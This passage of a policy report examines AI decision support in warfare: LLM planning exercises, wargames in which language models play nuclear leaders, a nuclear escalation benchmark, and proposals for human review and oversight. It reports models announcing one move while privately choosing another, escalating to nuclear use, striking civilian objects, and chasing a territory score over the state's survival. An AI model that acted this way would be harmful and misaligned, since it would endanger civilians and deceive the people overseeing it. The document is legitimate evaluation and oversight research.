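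His team found a good use for the same weakness. US Forces Japan has to keep forces ready, manage an alliance and carry out policy, often all at once, under different authorities and with different measures of success. The planners had the models describe the command's purpose in several competing ways, then looked for where each description failed. Each usually favoured one role at the expense of another. The team concluded that no single description was adequate and recommended that the commander accept three separate roles, each with its own priorities.

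A sceptic could object that this recommendation also avoids a choice, since it does not settle which of the three roles should take priority when they conflict. Denzel answers that the roles are separate and that the commander knowingly accepted this. His account is one planner's personal view, with no figures and no second staff working without the models, so it cannot establish how often machine-written plans hide a choice. But it describes a fault that the DASH scores could not have detected, because an entirely workable plan can still leave the hardest question open.

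### Staffs that rely on the machine

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two exercises in July 2025 in which instructors at the US Army War College saw a related problem. The teams used Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o.

In the first exercise, student strategists had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the machine's first recommendation, so they did not follow it blindly. But they left out Taiwan throughout, and the software did not prompt them to consider it. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models can only extend patterns from their training data and cannot reason about something that nobody has mentioned.

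That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. The public text used to train the model includes a great deal about Taiwan, and a different question might have led the model to mention it. The facilitator also remarked that student proposals had been omitting Taiwan ever since it faded from the news, which suggests a human habit at least as much as a limit of the software. The exercise does show that a team cannot count on the software to point out what the team has missed.

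The second exercise, on 18 July, gives better evidence of how people behave. Because of earlier experience, the organisers at first discouraged one team from using the software. Once they allowed it, the team immediately asked Donovan for a plan. The plan looked valid but did not account for the limits on the team's resources, and the players built on it for half an hour before they noticed. Even then, one of them defended it by saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

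Psychologists call the first part of this anchoring, in which people's later thinking stays close to an initial suggestion. The player's remark is an example of automation bias. Both weaken the usual assurance that a person will check the machine's plan, because the plan had already shaped how these people saw the problem. The error was an ordinary one about resources, which a staff officer could have caught with a list of available units. An error about the political aim would have been harder to spot, because there is no similar list to check it against.

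Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. It consists of two events and one remark, and no team played the same game without the software. Staffs working without software also become attached to bad plans, especially the commander's. Nguyen's experience in DASH 3 shows that people can treat a machine's plan as a draft and improve it. The War College team started from the machine's answer before forming its own view of the problem. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that planners think a problem through before they ask the software. That would use up some of the time the software saves, perhaps most of it when a plan takes eight seconds to generate.

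## Crisis simulations with automated decision-makers

The Air Force's planning tools prepared options for a general, who made the decision. Other researchers have simulated crises in which a machine makes the decisions, including whether to escalate (move the conflict to a more violent or dangerous level). Governments escalate mainly to change what an opponent is willing to do, so these simulations are more directly relevant to political aims than a test of tanker routes.

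### A blockade that nobody understood

In 2020 the American research institute RAND published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, by Wong and colleagues, which describes a wargame with human players, set in a fictional future East Asia full of autonomous weapons. In the game, China delegated many battlefield decisions to AI but had crews on its submarines and ships. The United States and Japan left decisions mostly to people and sent mostly uncrewed craft.

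According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organisation, China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could see no point in this, and the blockade failed. China then turned to submarine warfare, sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship and shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. Nobody had died so far, which may have made these attacks seem low-risk. But Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine. China fired missiles at the allied fleet, which withdrew out of range, and China declared victory. The Americans said they would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers next.

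RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, but the foundation's account better supports misjudgment as the cause. None of the moves it describes came too fast for a person to stop. The Americans misread the blockade, and China misjudged how its enemies would react to losing machines.

Players also switched their systems to more autonomous settings to signal resolve. During an exercise, for example, the allies set their ships' missile defences to full autonomy, and China only watched. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially an opponent's signals that it wants to de-escalate.

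RAND judged escalation least likely when people decide and machines are exposed to attack, and most likely when machines decide and people are exposed. In its game, the allies had the safer arrangement, but they reacted while China chose when to escalate. Keeping decisions with people therefore put the allies at a disadvantage, though one exploratory game cannot show how often that would happen. In the same year, Johnson argued on theoretical grounds that decision support would destabilise crises if it replaced human empathy and intuition. Neither Johnson nor RAND had a machine whose choices they could observe.

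### Language models as national leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One state had more nuclear warheads and the other had a larger army, much like the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

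On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once. They chose from a menu of 30 actions:

- eight concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender
- a return of all forces to their positions before the crisis
- eleven diplomatic, economic and conventional military actions
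- ten nuclear actions, from announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration to attacking the enemy's capital and cities

Payne gave each action a value between −95 and 1,000 but did not show it to the models. The side whose action had the higher value generally gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. Nine games could run for up to 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the side with more territory at the deadline would win. Nuclear actions also carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that raised them by one to three steps on the menu, and only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental.

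The table counts both sides of each model's game against itself, so each model played 14 sides.

| | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins and losses against other models | 8–4 | 4–8 | 6–6 |
| Reached limited nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached a threat against cities or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached full nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level of limited nuclear use. That figure somewhat overstates actual use, because two of the actions above that level only threaten or prepare a strike on cities. Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, in a scenario where, according to the briefing, whoever struck first would probably survive. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a less severe action it had chosen.

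GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when it had a deadline. It lost all four open-ended games against other models and won six of its eight games with deadlines. It reached the level of nuclear use on one of the six sides it played without a deadline and on all eight it played with one. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

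### Threats and concessions

The models made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that". Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them (27%). Payne concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, but the other 73% includes opponents who stayed at the same level. Opponents de-escalated even less often after an action at the level of nuclear use, in four or five of 28 cases. To judge whether the threats had any effect, one would also need to know how often opponents de-escalated without being threatened.

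No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was about to lose. The most accommodating action taken was returning all forces to their starting positions, which accounted for 45 choices, or 6.9%. Payne writes that no model chose accommodation or withdrawal, only less violence. That claim depends on not counting the return of forces as either one, though pulling back every unit would be a large concession in many real crises. Even so, no model proposed a ceasefire in 329 turns, although that option was available.

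The rules discouraged concessions. A side that conceded usually lost territory, and one side's gain was always the other's loss, so the models could not win by reaching a settlement. But the scoring cannot explain the whole pattern, because a symbolic concession scored −5 and a return to the starting positions scored 0, a tiny difference on a scale that runs to 1,000. The briefings may explain more of it, since several included warnings that the state would lose its allies or its standing if it backed down. Payne suggests that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation, or that their training made escalation easier to learn than surrender.

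### A winning move that endangered the aim

One game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini shows how a move can make sense for a single turn and still work against the strategic aim. According to the briefing, the opponent wanted to overthrow the government, and defeat would end the nation's independence. The deadline was turn 20.

| Turn | What GPT-5.2 announced | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Move tactical nuclear weapons forward | The same |
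| 18 | Threaten a nuclear strike | A large conventional assault |
| 19 | Several tactical nuclear strikes | The same, but an accident turned it into full nuclear war |

At turn 19, GPT-5.2 was behind in territory, which it called "the only victory metric", and it expected Gemini to expand its own nuclear attacks. GPT-5.2 chose low-yield strikes on military targets in the disputed area, with the stated aim of forcing a halt before turn 20 without immediately provoking attacks on either homeland. Given the information it had, this was a reasonable way to avoid losing. Gemini had seen GPT-5.2 threaten more than it carried out, and predicted a conventional attack.

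The accident turned these strikes into an attack on Gemini's capital and cities, the outcome GPT-5.2 had tried to avoid. Full nuclear war was three steps above the strikes it chose. If accidents of one, two and three steps were equally likely, the strikes had about a 2% to 5% chance of destroying cities. GPT-5.2 described them as "controlled", although accidents occurred in 86% of the games.

The attack succeeded under the game's rules, and Payne describes Gemini as annihilated. But the attack ended the game before Gemini, which had just claimed a 95% nuclear superiority, could retaliate. In a real war, any surviving missiles would probably have hit GPT-5.2's cities, and the government it was trying to save might have fallen the same day.

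GPT-5.2's briefing equated defeat with national destruction and told it to consider all options, so it did not simply ignore the aim, and a human adviser with the same instructions might also have gambled. Payne says that his program never made the ultimate goal explicit. He assumed that it was the security of the state, and used territory as a proxy. As with the formula that gave COA-GPT no points for seizing its objective, the score did not fully measure the purpose, so a high score did not guarantee that the country survived.

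### One question, five answers

Payne's models faced each situation only once, so the games cannot show whether a model would make the same choice again. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested this by asking the same questions repeatedly. The researchers work at CSIS and at Scale AI, which sells planning software to the US armed forces. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country the model advised and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 responses.

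In the escalation scenarios, a model chose between no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. The share of answers recommending either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE, made by the Chinese company Baidu, to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it also recommended no escalation most often, in 58%.

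All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. A model that gave its most common answer 85% of the time would give it five times in a row about 44% of the time, so this result does not mean that the models answered at random. But a staff that asked only once could not tell whether it had received the usual answer.

The models' advice also depended on which country they were advising. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they advised North Korea. Jensen and colleagues note that different advice for different states may be strategically appropriate, and their design cannot show whether it was. The models may also have been predicting what North Korea would do instead of working out what it should do. When the researchers added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike, three models chose nuclear options more often.

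### Harm that grew during the war

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) examined which targets models choose once a conflict has begun. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 directed countries through 90 simulated crises in three regions. Drinkall counted attacks on civilian objects and gave the strikes a casualty value to measure how much civilian harm a model would tolerate.

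All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama chose an average of 3.47 such strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini. The average casualty value per strike rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A commander who approved a model's advice after watching its first few turns would therefore have underestimated the harm from its later strikes. The study did not score progress towards a political aim.

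### Where the results agree and conflict

The models differed greatly in all three experiments. Jensen and colleagues found statistically significant differences in escalation between 27 of the 28 pairs of models. A government choosing a model would therefore also be choosing, perhaps unintentionally, how readily its advice favoured force. Payne attributes personalities to the models, calling Claude a "calculating hawk" and Gemini a "madman". Some of these traits may be due to chance, because each model played only 14 sides and answers to identical questions varied so much. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all the findings.

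Nuclear weapons were used in 95% of Payne's games, but nuclear use made up at most 1.9% of answers in the benchmark. Part of the gap arises because the first figure counts whole games and the second counts single answers. Payne's average game had about 16 turns and so about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 1.9% chance of being nuclear use, about 45% of such games would include at least one. The rest of the gap probably reflects the design of Payne's game, in which the opponent might already have used nuclear weapons and the rules rewarded the more forceful move. In the benchmark, each question stood alone and no answer earned points.

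Payne's finding that no model made a concession also seems less general when compared with Gemini's 58% for no escalation. The models and questions differed, and declining to escalate is not the same as conceding. Still, the comparison suggests that the game's rules and briefings partly caused the lack of concessions Payne observed.

### From simulations to real forces

Prompts can change a model's advice even when the crisis stays the same. Jensen and colleagues cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Payne's briefings were forceful. According to one, success "requires decisive nuclear action", and another described the leader the model was playing as unpredictable. Payne replies that each model played both roles, and that the models behaved differently under identical briefings. The briefings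 therefore did not fully determine the models' behavior, but calmer ones might still have made all three models more restrained.

The choice of answer options matters for a similar reason. None of the benchmark's five options would let the cabinet in the strait example open talks with the naval officers. Jensen and colleagues used fixed options so they could compare answers, and they warn that such options can leave out what a model would otherwise have suggested.

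Developers have since replaced many of these models, including all three in Payne's study. Their successors may behave differently. However, Payne saw parallels with an earlier study of simple cooperation games, in which an older Gemini model was also ruthless and OpenAI's models also cooperative. Drinkall cautions that tests of public models cannot predict the behaviour of versions adapted for military use.

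The models also need to be compared with people, because people escalate in games too, as RAND's players did. The best direct comparison is *Human vs. Machine* (2024), in which 107 national security experts and simulated players faced a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Jensen and colleagues, the models could be more aggressive than the experts. But that game had no nuclear options, and no people have played Payne's game. Such a test could follow the games in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*. In early 2023, CSIS recruited players with at least ten years' experience in national security and randomly varied what they knew about a rival's use of AI.

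Real leaders have not used nuclear weapons in a crisis between great powers, so they seem to have shown much more restraint than the models. But Payne points out that this record covers only about 80 years and may be partly due to luck.

The simulations are poor evidence of how a nuclear war might start, mainly because no state is known to let a language model decide whether to escalate. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting one make nuclear decisions. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control of these decisions.

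The simulations are better evidence about advice. The pledges do not prevent a staff from asking a model to draft a leader's options, and they do not cover conventional attacks, the stage at which RAND's crisis escalated out of control. If a model drafts three options and never includes a concession, a leader who keeps full authority may never consider one. A staff also cannot rely on a model's restraint in an earlier test. An evaluator who saw GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have thought it too timid and had little warning of what it did when time was running out.

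## Proposals for command, law and oversight

Some governments have pledged to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but those pledges do not cover conventional strikes. Most proposals to fill that gap concern how officers work with the software: which decisions they keep, who advises them, what they record and how they train. The evidence for these measures comes mainly from accidents and from comparisons of campaigns that differed in many other ways.

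### Reserving some judgements for people

Summers argues that Western armed forces cannot keep their present model of oversight and also choose targets at machine speed. He wants allied governments to agree now, before the forces have fully integrated the systems, on which judgements to reserve for people. This would limit the harm done when a score replaces the strategic aim, because a person would make some decisions regardless of the score.

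Armed forces already work this way with automated air defences, whose limits a person sets in advance. Their promises about target lists are less specific. American commanders quoted in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* distinguish AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth telling senators that "humans make decisions".

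Under both statements, a person gives the final approval, but by then software may have found the target, ranked it and left out the alternatives. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, made this point at a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, saying that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," Oliverio reported.

A more useful list would name particular judgements. In the strait, the cabinet might reserve for itself decisions on any strike within a kilometre of the naval headquarters and any change to the number of civilian deaths allowed per strike. The delay depends on how many strikes the list covers. If it covered 3% of 300 daily strikes, senior officials would have nine decisions a day and could probably consider each one properly. At 30% they would have 90, and would soon hand the work to deputies.

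The Gaza war suggests that only a higher headquarters should be able to change the score at which someone becomes a suspect. According to one officer, his unit lowered that score on days when it had too few names. Reserving the decision for a higher headquarters would have added little delay, and a senior officer would have had to decide openly to accept more mistakes. The result might have been the same, since the officer's superiors were demanding more targets.

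### Two questions about one compound

Under British targeting doctrine, the legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully act, and the policy adviser makes the political judgement about whether it should. The policy adviser therefore considers drawbacks that a ranking of targets by military value leaves out.

Summers gives the example of a senior enemy commander, responsible for scores of coalition deaths, whom intelligence has located in a compound in a densely populated area. The force has positively identified him, and a strike would be lawful. The legal adviser can determine this largely from the target file, which contains evidence of his identity and an estimate of civilian harm.

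The policy adviser needs facts from outside the file. Suppose the commander's brother leads a faction whose consent a peace settlement will need, an ally's parliament votes on Thursday on keeping its troops in the coalition, and residents near the compound have been telling patrols where the enemy buries bombs. The adviser might then recommend waiting until Friday, or striking the commander on a road outside the town. The strike on the compound would remain lawful in the meantime unless the facts in the file changed.

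An adviser can also roughly compare the military gain with the political harm. If the commander's death stops two attacks a month until a successor takes over three months later, the strike prevents six attacks. If angry neighbours stop reporting buried bombs, and one more attack a month succeeds for a year, the strike causes twelve. These numbers are invented, and a real adviser would have to guess most of them. But even an accurate estimate of collateral damage would not include the twelve later attacks.

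The main demand is on the adviser's time. An adviser who spends an hour on each case can cover about ten a day. That is enough for senior commanders but far too few for the 1,000 targets that the United States struck on the first day in Iran, so a force would also need a rule for choosing which cases the adviser sees. The British doctrine shows that a force can ask both questions, but not that it can do so for 1,000 targets a day.

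Other allies have less published doctrine to build on. According to an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, published Australian doctrine contains no standard that applies to a commander who approves a machine-written recommendation in under 90 seconds.

### A recorded point of decision

In RUSI's *The Hour That Worked*, the guest author Burak Oktenli proposes that every operation should include a point at which someone exercises authority over the use of force and checks the data behind it, and that this point should be open to later inspection. He is responding to strikes that happen faster than anyone can review them, and bases the proposal on a comparison of two American operations against Iran.

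In the first, on the night of 21 June 2025, B-2 bombers dropped 14 bunker-busting bombs on the nuclear sites at Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired Tomahawk missiles at Isfahan. The lead pilot did not decide whether to attack Fordow, which weapon to use or how many to drop. Planners and engineers had settled those questions over the preceding years and tested the bomb repeatedly. The second was the campaign that began in February 2026. On its first day a missile hit the school at Minab, which planners had targeted using data roughly nine years out of date. Oktenli argues that shortening the targeting cycle to seconds removed the time in which someone would have checked the data.

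He answers two objections. The first is that a few nuclear sites that analysts had watched for years were easier targets than a long list assembled in days. He accepts this, but replies that the school was not hard to find and that no step in the process required anyone to ask whether the data were still accurate. The second is that planners cannot script most operations in advance. He accepts this too, and asks only that operations keep a point for decision and checking, whatever their tempo.

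The comparison is still weak evidence. If one strike in 1,000 went as badly wrong as Minab, an operation with 14 bombs would avoid such an error about 99% of the time, whatever its command arrangements. CNN's report that commanders bypassed warnings in a database also complicates Oktenli's account, because it implies that a check existed and people skipped it. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, by three of the institute's own researchers, also treats Minab as a human error. It attributes the error to a lack of diligence and says that cuts to the offices responsible for reducing civilian harm probably made it worse.

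If people skipped a check, a record would help only if the strike could not go ahead until an officer signed that the data were current. Signing would take seconds, and looking at a recent satellite image first would take minutes.

Allies have a particular interest in keeping those minutes. NATO operations have long relied on "red cards", which let a national representative refuse to take part in a strike that would break their country's rules. The representative needs time to see the target, the intelligence and the legal basis. Oktenli points out that NATO's current standards do not settle how red cards would work in a process that takes seconds.

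Checking the data behind a strike does not show whether the strike served its strategic aim. An inspector could confirm that the planners of June 2025 had matched the right bomb to Fordow, yet the United States was at war over Iran's nuclear programme again within a year. INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* proposes a broader record, a continuous archive of decisions and operator inputs that staffs could use to revise strategy as well as tactics. That would be more useful when results become clear only later, provided somebody compared the archive with progress towards the aim.

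### Pauses to review the aim

Slow procedures used to give leaders time to reconsider. Watson (2026), in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, counts delay, bureaucratic friction and political oversight among the natural limits on turning destructive capability into actual force. If software removes the delay, a government could restore some of it by scheduling pauses in planned strikes so that senior officials can ask whether the strikes still serve the strategic aim.

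Scheduling reviews by the number of strikes would work better than scheduling them by the calendar. Under a weekly review, a faster force carries out more strikes between meetings, whereas a review after every 400 strikes sets the same limit for every force. At 200 strikes a day, a force would stop for review after every two days of striking. If each review took six hours, it would lose about 11% of its striking time. During reviews, it could still intercept missiles and hit launchers that were about to fire. But an enemy who learned the timetable would use the pauses to move and repair equipment, which might be a bigger setback for the force than the lost time.

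This schedule is an illustration, not the practice of any force. The Iran war gives little reason to expect much from pauses alone. The April truce and June memorandum gave Washington time to reconsider its aims, but the United States resumed bombing when Iran attacked merchant ships again, even though earlier strikes had not reopened the strait.

### Training officers to question recommendations

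In 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) says that the batteries ran in a largely automatic mode, which had conditioned their operators to trust the output. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that when the system's assumptions no longer held, the operators had no way to question its sensor data.

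Many specialists therefore want better training. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the September hearing that people who work with targeting and intelligence systems need specialised instruction. Patricia Brennan, an American lieutenant colonel, argues in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. Of these measures, training slows wartime operations the least because most of it happens beforehand, although a trained officer will presumably stop to check more often.

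The Patriot case also shows the limit of training, because even a sceptical operator would have had nothing to compare the display with. Officers need to know how often a system is wrong and in what conditions. In evaluations by the 18th Airborne Corps, as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. Kane and Chaudhry say that nobody outside the programme can tell whether that gap has since closed. An officer who knew that four identifications in ten were wrong would check every one, but might sensibly check only a sample if the error rate were one in 50.

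Knowing the error rate would help officers catch wrong identifications, but it would not prompt them to ask whether a correctly identified target was worth striking. The students at the US Army War College built on a machine's plan for half an hour before noticing that it did not account for their resources. Officers would need separate practice with plans that are feasible and lawful but work against the strategic aim.

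### What Directive 3000.09 covers

*DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the main American policy on autonomous weapons and replaced a version from 2012. It requires designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or prompt the operator for more input.

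Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected, are exempt from this review. So are some systems that defend bases and crewed ships under an operator's supervision.

The directive does not apply to systems "that are not weapon systems", so it does not cover programs that recommend targets for a person to approve, the main way armed forces used AI in Gaza and Iran. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the kill chain itself as a weapon system, which would bring such programs under the directive. But if a person still selected each target, the department could class the chain as semi-autonomous. The chain would then have to meet the testing requirements but would not need the three approvals.

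The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews. A week later Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to Hegseth that a hurried update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He warned that the United States could lose access to bases or airspace in an allied country after a single incident, and that an adversary might deliberately cause one by manipulating a hastily fielded system. A small tactical failure could therefore do serious strategic damage. Gallego also asked how the update would address targeting recommendations from decision support systems.

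The deadline fell on 3 September. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* had described the update as pending. Oliverio, reporting on the 16 September hearing, still cited the 2023 directive as the rule in force.

The law does not ensure that tactical action serves strategic aims. According to Lyngaas, it makes commanders responsible for decisions to kill and the consequences of those decisions, but places no explicit limits on where in the kill chain they may use AI. American targeting doctrine requires officers to positively identify a target, weigh the expected civilian harm and obtain a legal review. Like the British legal adviser's question, these requirements concern whether the force may strike.

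### The IAPS memo

Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the research institute IAPS, argue that policymakers have neglected these systems because they assume that software which only advises leaves human judgement intact. The memo has four recommendations:

- **Accountability.** The Pentagon should extend Directive 3000.09 to decision support. One named person should answer for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force, and operators should carefully review each machine-generated target at every stage. The department should also keep readable logs of how the system reached its output, and lawyers should review the system as a "means or method of warfare".
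- **Research.** The government should pay for more testing, for protection against tampering, and for realistic trials that measure whether a system follows its operators' intent under time pressure.
- **Purchasing.** The Pentagon should buy only systems that resist manipulation and reliably follow the intent of commanders and operators.
- **Training.** Operators, commanders and technical staff should learn how the systems fail and how to limit the damage.

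Requiring careful review at every stage would reduce speed the most. The table uses an invented figure of half an hour for the total time officers spend on each target.

| Targets reviewed per day | Hours of review | Officers needed on 12-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 300 (roughly the average struck in Iran after the first day) | 150 | 13 |
| 1,000 (struck on the first day) | 500 | 42 |
| 5,000 (Maven's reported capacity) | 2,500 | 208 |

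A large headquarters could find 13 officers without much trouble, and probably 42, but it would struggle to find 208 with the right training. The number of officers needed depends on whether they must review every target the system generates or only those the force means to strike. Reviewing only the targets the force means to strike would be feasible, but it would miss anything the software had left out of the list.

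Naming an accountable person could give one officer a reason to slow down when everyone else is asking for more targets. It could also give an organisation someone to blame for a failure that began with old data or an impossible workload. The memo cites known weaknesses of AI models and of the people who rely on them, such as automation bias. It acknowledges that researchers have observed the technical failures in experiments, and argues only that these could plausibly occur in military use.

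Their examples of those failures include a system that learns to favour low-value targets because they are easy to confirm, and one that recommends escalation because it gives too little weight to politics. But their review rules mostly concern whether a target is correct, lawful and traceable to a person. The British policy adviser's question would be a useful addition to those rules.

### The pressure to adopt AI quickly

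Since January 2026 the Pentagon has mostly moved in the opposite direction. That month it issued a strategy to become an "'AI-first' warfighting force", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Kane and Chaudhry write that its main provisions let a Barrier Removal Board waive non-statutory requirements on testing, contracting and hiring, and require the department to adopt the most advanced AI models within 30 days of their release. RUSI reports that organisers who leave AI out of a military exercise can also face a review by the department's cost directors.

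NSPM-11 added more pressure in June by calling for the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and ordering the department to end contracts with companies that restrict how it uses their technology. One of its four pillars was assurance, meaning that systems should be reliable and controllable. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum named no office to provide assurance and directed no money towards it.

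The offices that might do the work have shrunk. Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent testing office roughly in half in May 2025, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the division in charge of the responsible use of AI. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), that division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. By April, the department had yet to complete 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan for responsible AI.

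The plan is not binding. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told KJZZ that the six principles behind it come from a memo, not a department instruction. The GAO surveyed ten officials about their AI projects. Four said the requirements did not align with those principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after it entered use.

In the defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year, Congress required the Pentagon to set up a place to test AI systems, a team to evaluate them and a committee to settle who is accountable for overseeing them. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon had missed the deadline for all three by August 2026.

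Members of Congress heard about a similar problem in September, at a Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission hearing on military AI and human rights. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA testified that the armed forces have limited ability to find out whether AI contributes to wrongful targeting of civilians. Federal law requires the Pentagon to run a centre for protecting civilians. But according to Oliverio, a review released by the department's inspector general in May found that the wider effort to reduce civilian harm had lost staff and funding for its data platform, and that its senior steering committee had stopped meeting. Chapa wanted policymakers to ask whether anyone could audit a system's decisions afterwards, and warned that this can be hard with complex systems.

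The department has continued to speed up. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to supply robotic and autonomous systems to all the services. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that guidance setting deadlines for establishing the command followed two months later.

### The objection from speed

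The main argument against any measure that adds a review is that it slows an army down, and an army that spends half an hour on each target may lose to one that spends half a minute. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," Hegseth said when he announced the command, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Task & Purpose adds that China and Russia have "no qualms" about replacing people with AI. RAND's wargame gave this argument some support, since the side that kept people in charge spent much of the game reacting.

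The effect of a delay depends on the target. A bunker will still be there the next day, but a mobile launcher may not. Suppose that launchers stay in one place for 20 minutes on average and are equally likely to leave at any moment. The chance that a launcher is still there after *t* minutes is e^(−t/20), which is 78% after five minutes and 22% after thirty. Most of the launchers would therefore leave during a half-hour review.

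One reply is that officials can do much of the reviewing before the target appears. In the strait, the cabinet could approve strikes on any launcher that isn't near the naval headquarters, and a crew could then attack within seconds. This applies Oktenli's argument for making the hard decisions early, when people have time and information. But an early decision can go out of date, as it would if talks opened with the launcher crews, so the cabinet would need a quick way to withdraw its approval.

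Another reply is that reviewing targets may not be what limits a campaign. After the first day in Iran, the United States struck far fewer targets than Maven could reportedly process, so carefully checking the chosen targets might not have reduced the total much. Some of the most valuable gains in speed also involve no decision to strike, such as a faster warning that helps a crew avoid a missile, and these do not require a policy adviser. The Washington Institute reports that the head of Air Force Special Operations Command said AI had cut the time to get intelligence into the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

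Kane and Chaudhry argue that proper testing would speed up adoption, because operators bypass systems they do not trust. Special operators in Somalia, for example, disconnected Maven's first algorithms. The Pentagon also missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects, so removing rules did not by itself deliver working systems on time. This argument supports testing before a war more strongly than review during one.

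These replies are strongest when the force already has the advantage. American aircraft quickly won control of the sky over Iran and could return the next day for a target they had missed. A force under heavy missile attack from an equal opponent might not get a second chance, and no recent campaign shows how much review it would have time for. The case for strict review is therefore strong for planned strikes on fixed targets but weak for defence against incoming weapons, where even the 2023 directive exempts some supervised systems from senior approval. Fleeting targets such as mobile launchers fall in between, and the case for strict review of those strikes depends on how well the government can decide in advance.

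### When leaders have not settled the aim

A policy adviser can say whether an action should go ahead only in relation to something the government wants. For example, the proposal might be to kill the commander of the coastal state's navy. If the cabinet hopes to reopen the strait by agreement with him, the strike is a serious mistake. If it wants to overthrow his government, his death might help, and if it only wants to weaken the navy for some years, his death would probably help. The target file could contain the same evidence and the same estimate of civilian harm in all three cases.

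If the cabinet has not chosen an aim, advisers have to guess it. Their guesses will differ, and more time will not help them. The other measures also depend on the cabinet's choice. Without it, officials cannot tell which targets to reserve, commanders who pause have no standard for judging the strikes so far, and officers trained to question recommendations can question only their accuracy and legality. American leaders in the Iran war moved between regime change, disarmament and a nuclear agreement, so a review on one date could have approved a strike that a review a few weeks later would have refused.

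Advisers can still report that they have no answer. A British policy adviser could write on the file that the strike's value depends on whether the government wants to negotiate with the target, and send the question to ministers. Ministers would then at least see the choice before the strike removed it. They may have reasons to leave the question open, such as a divided coalition or a wish to keep the enemy uncertain. If they do leave it open, officers will probably consider only the questions they can answer, and approve the strike if it is lawful and has some military value.

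## Proposals for the design and testing of the systems

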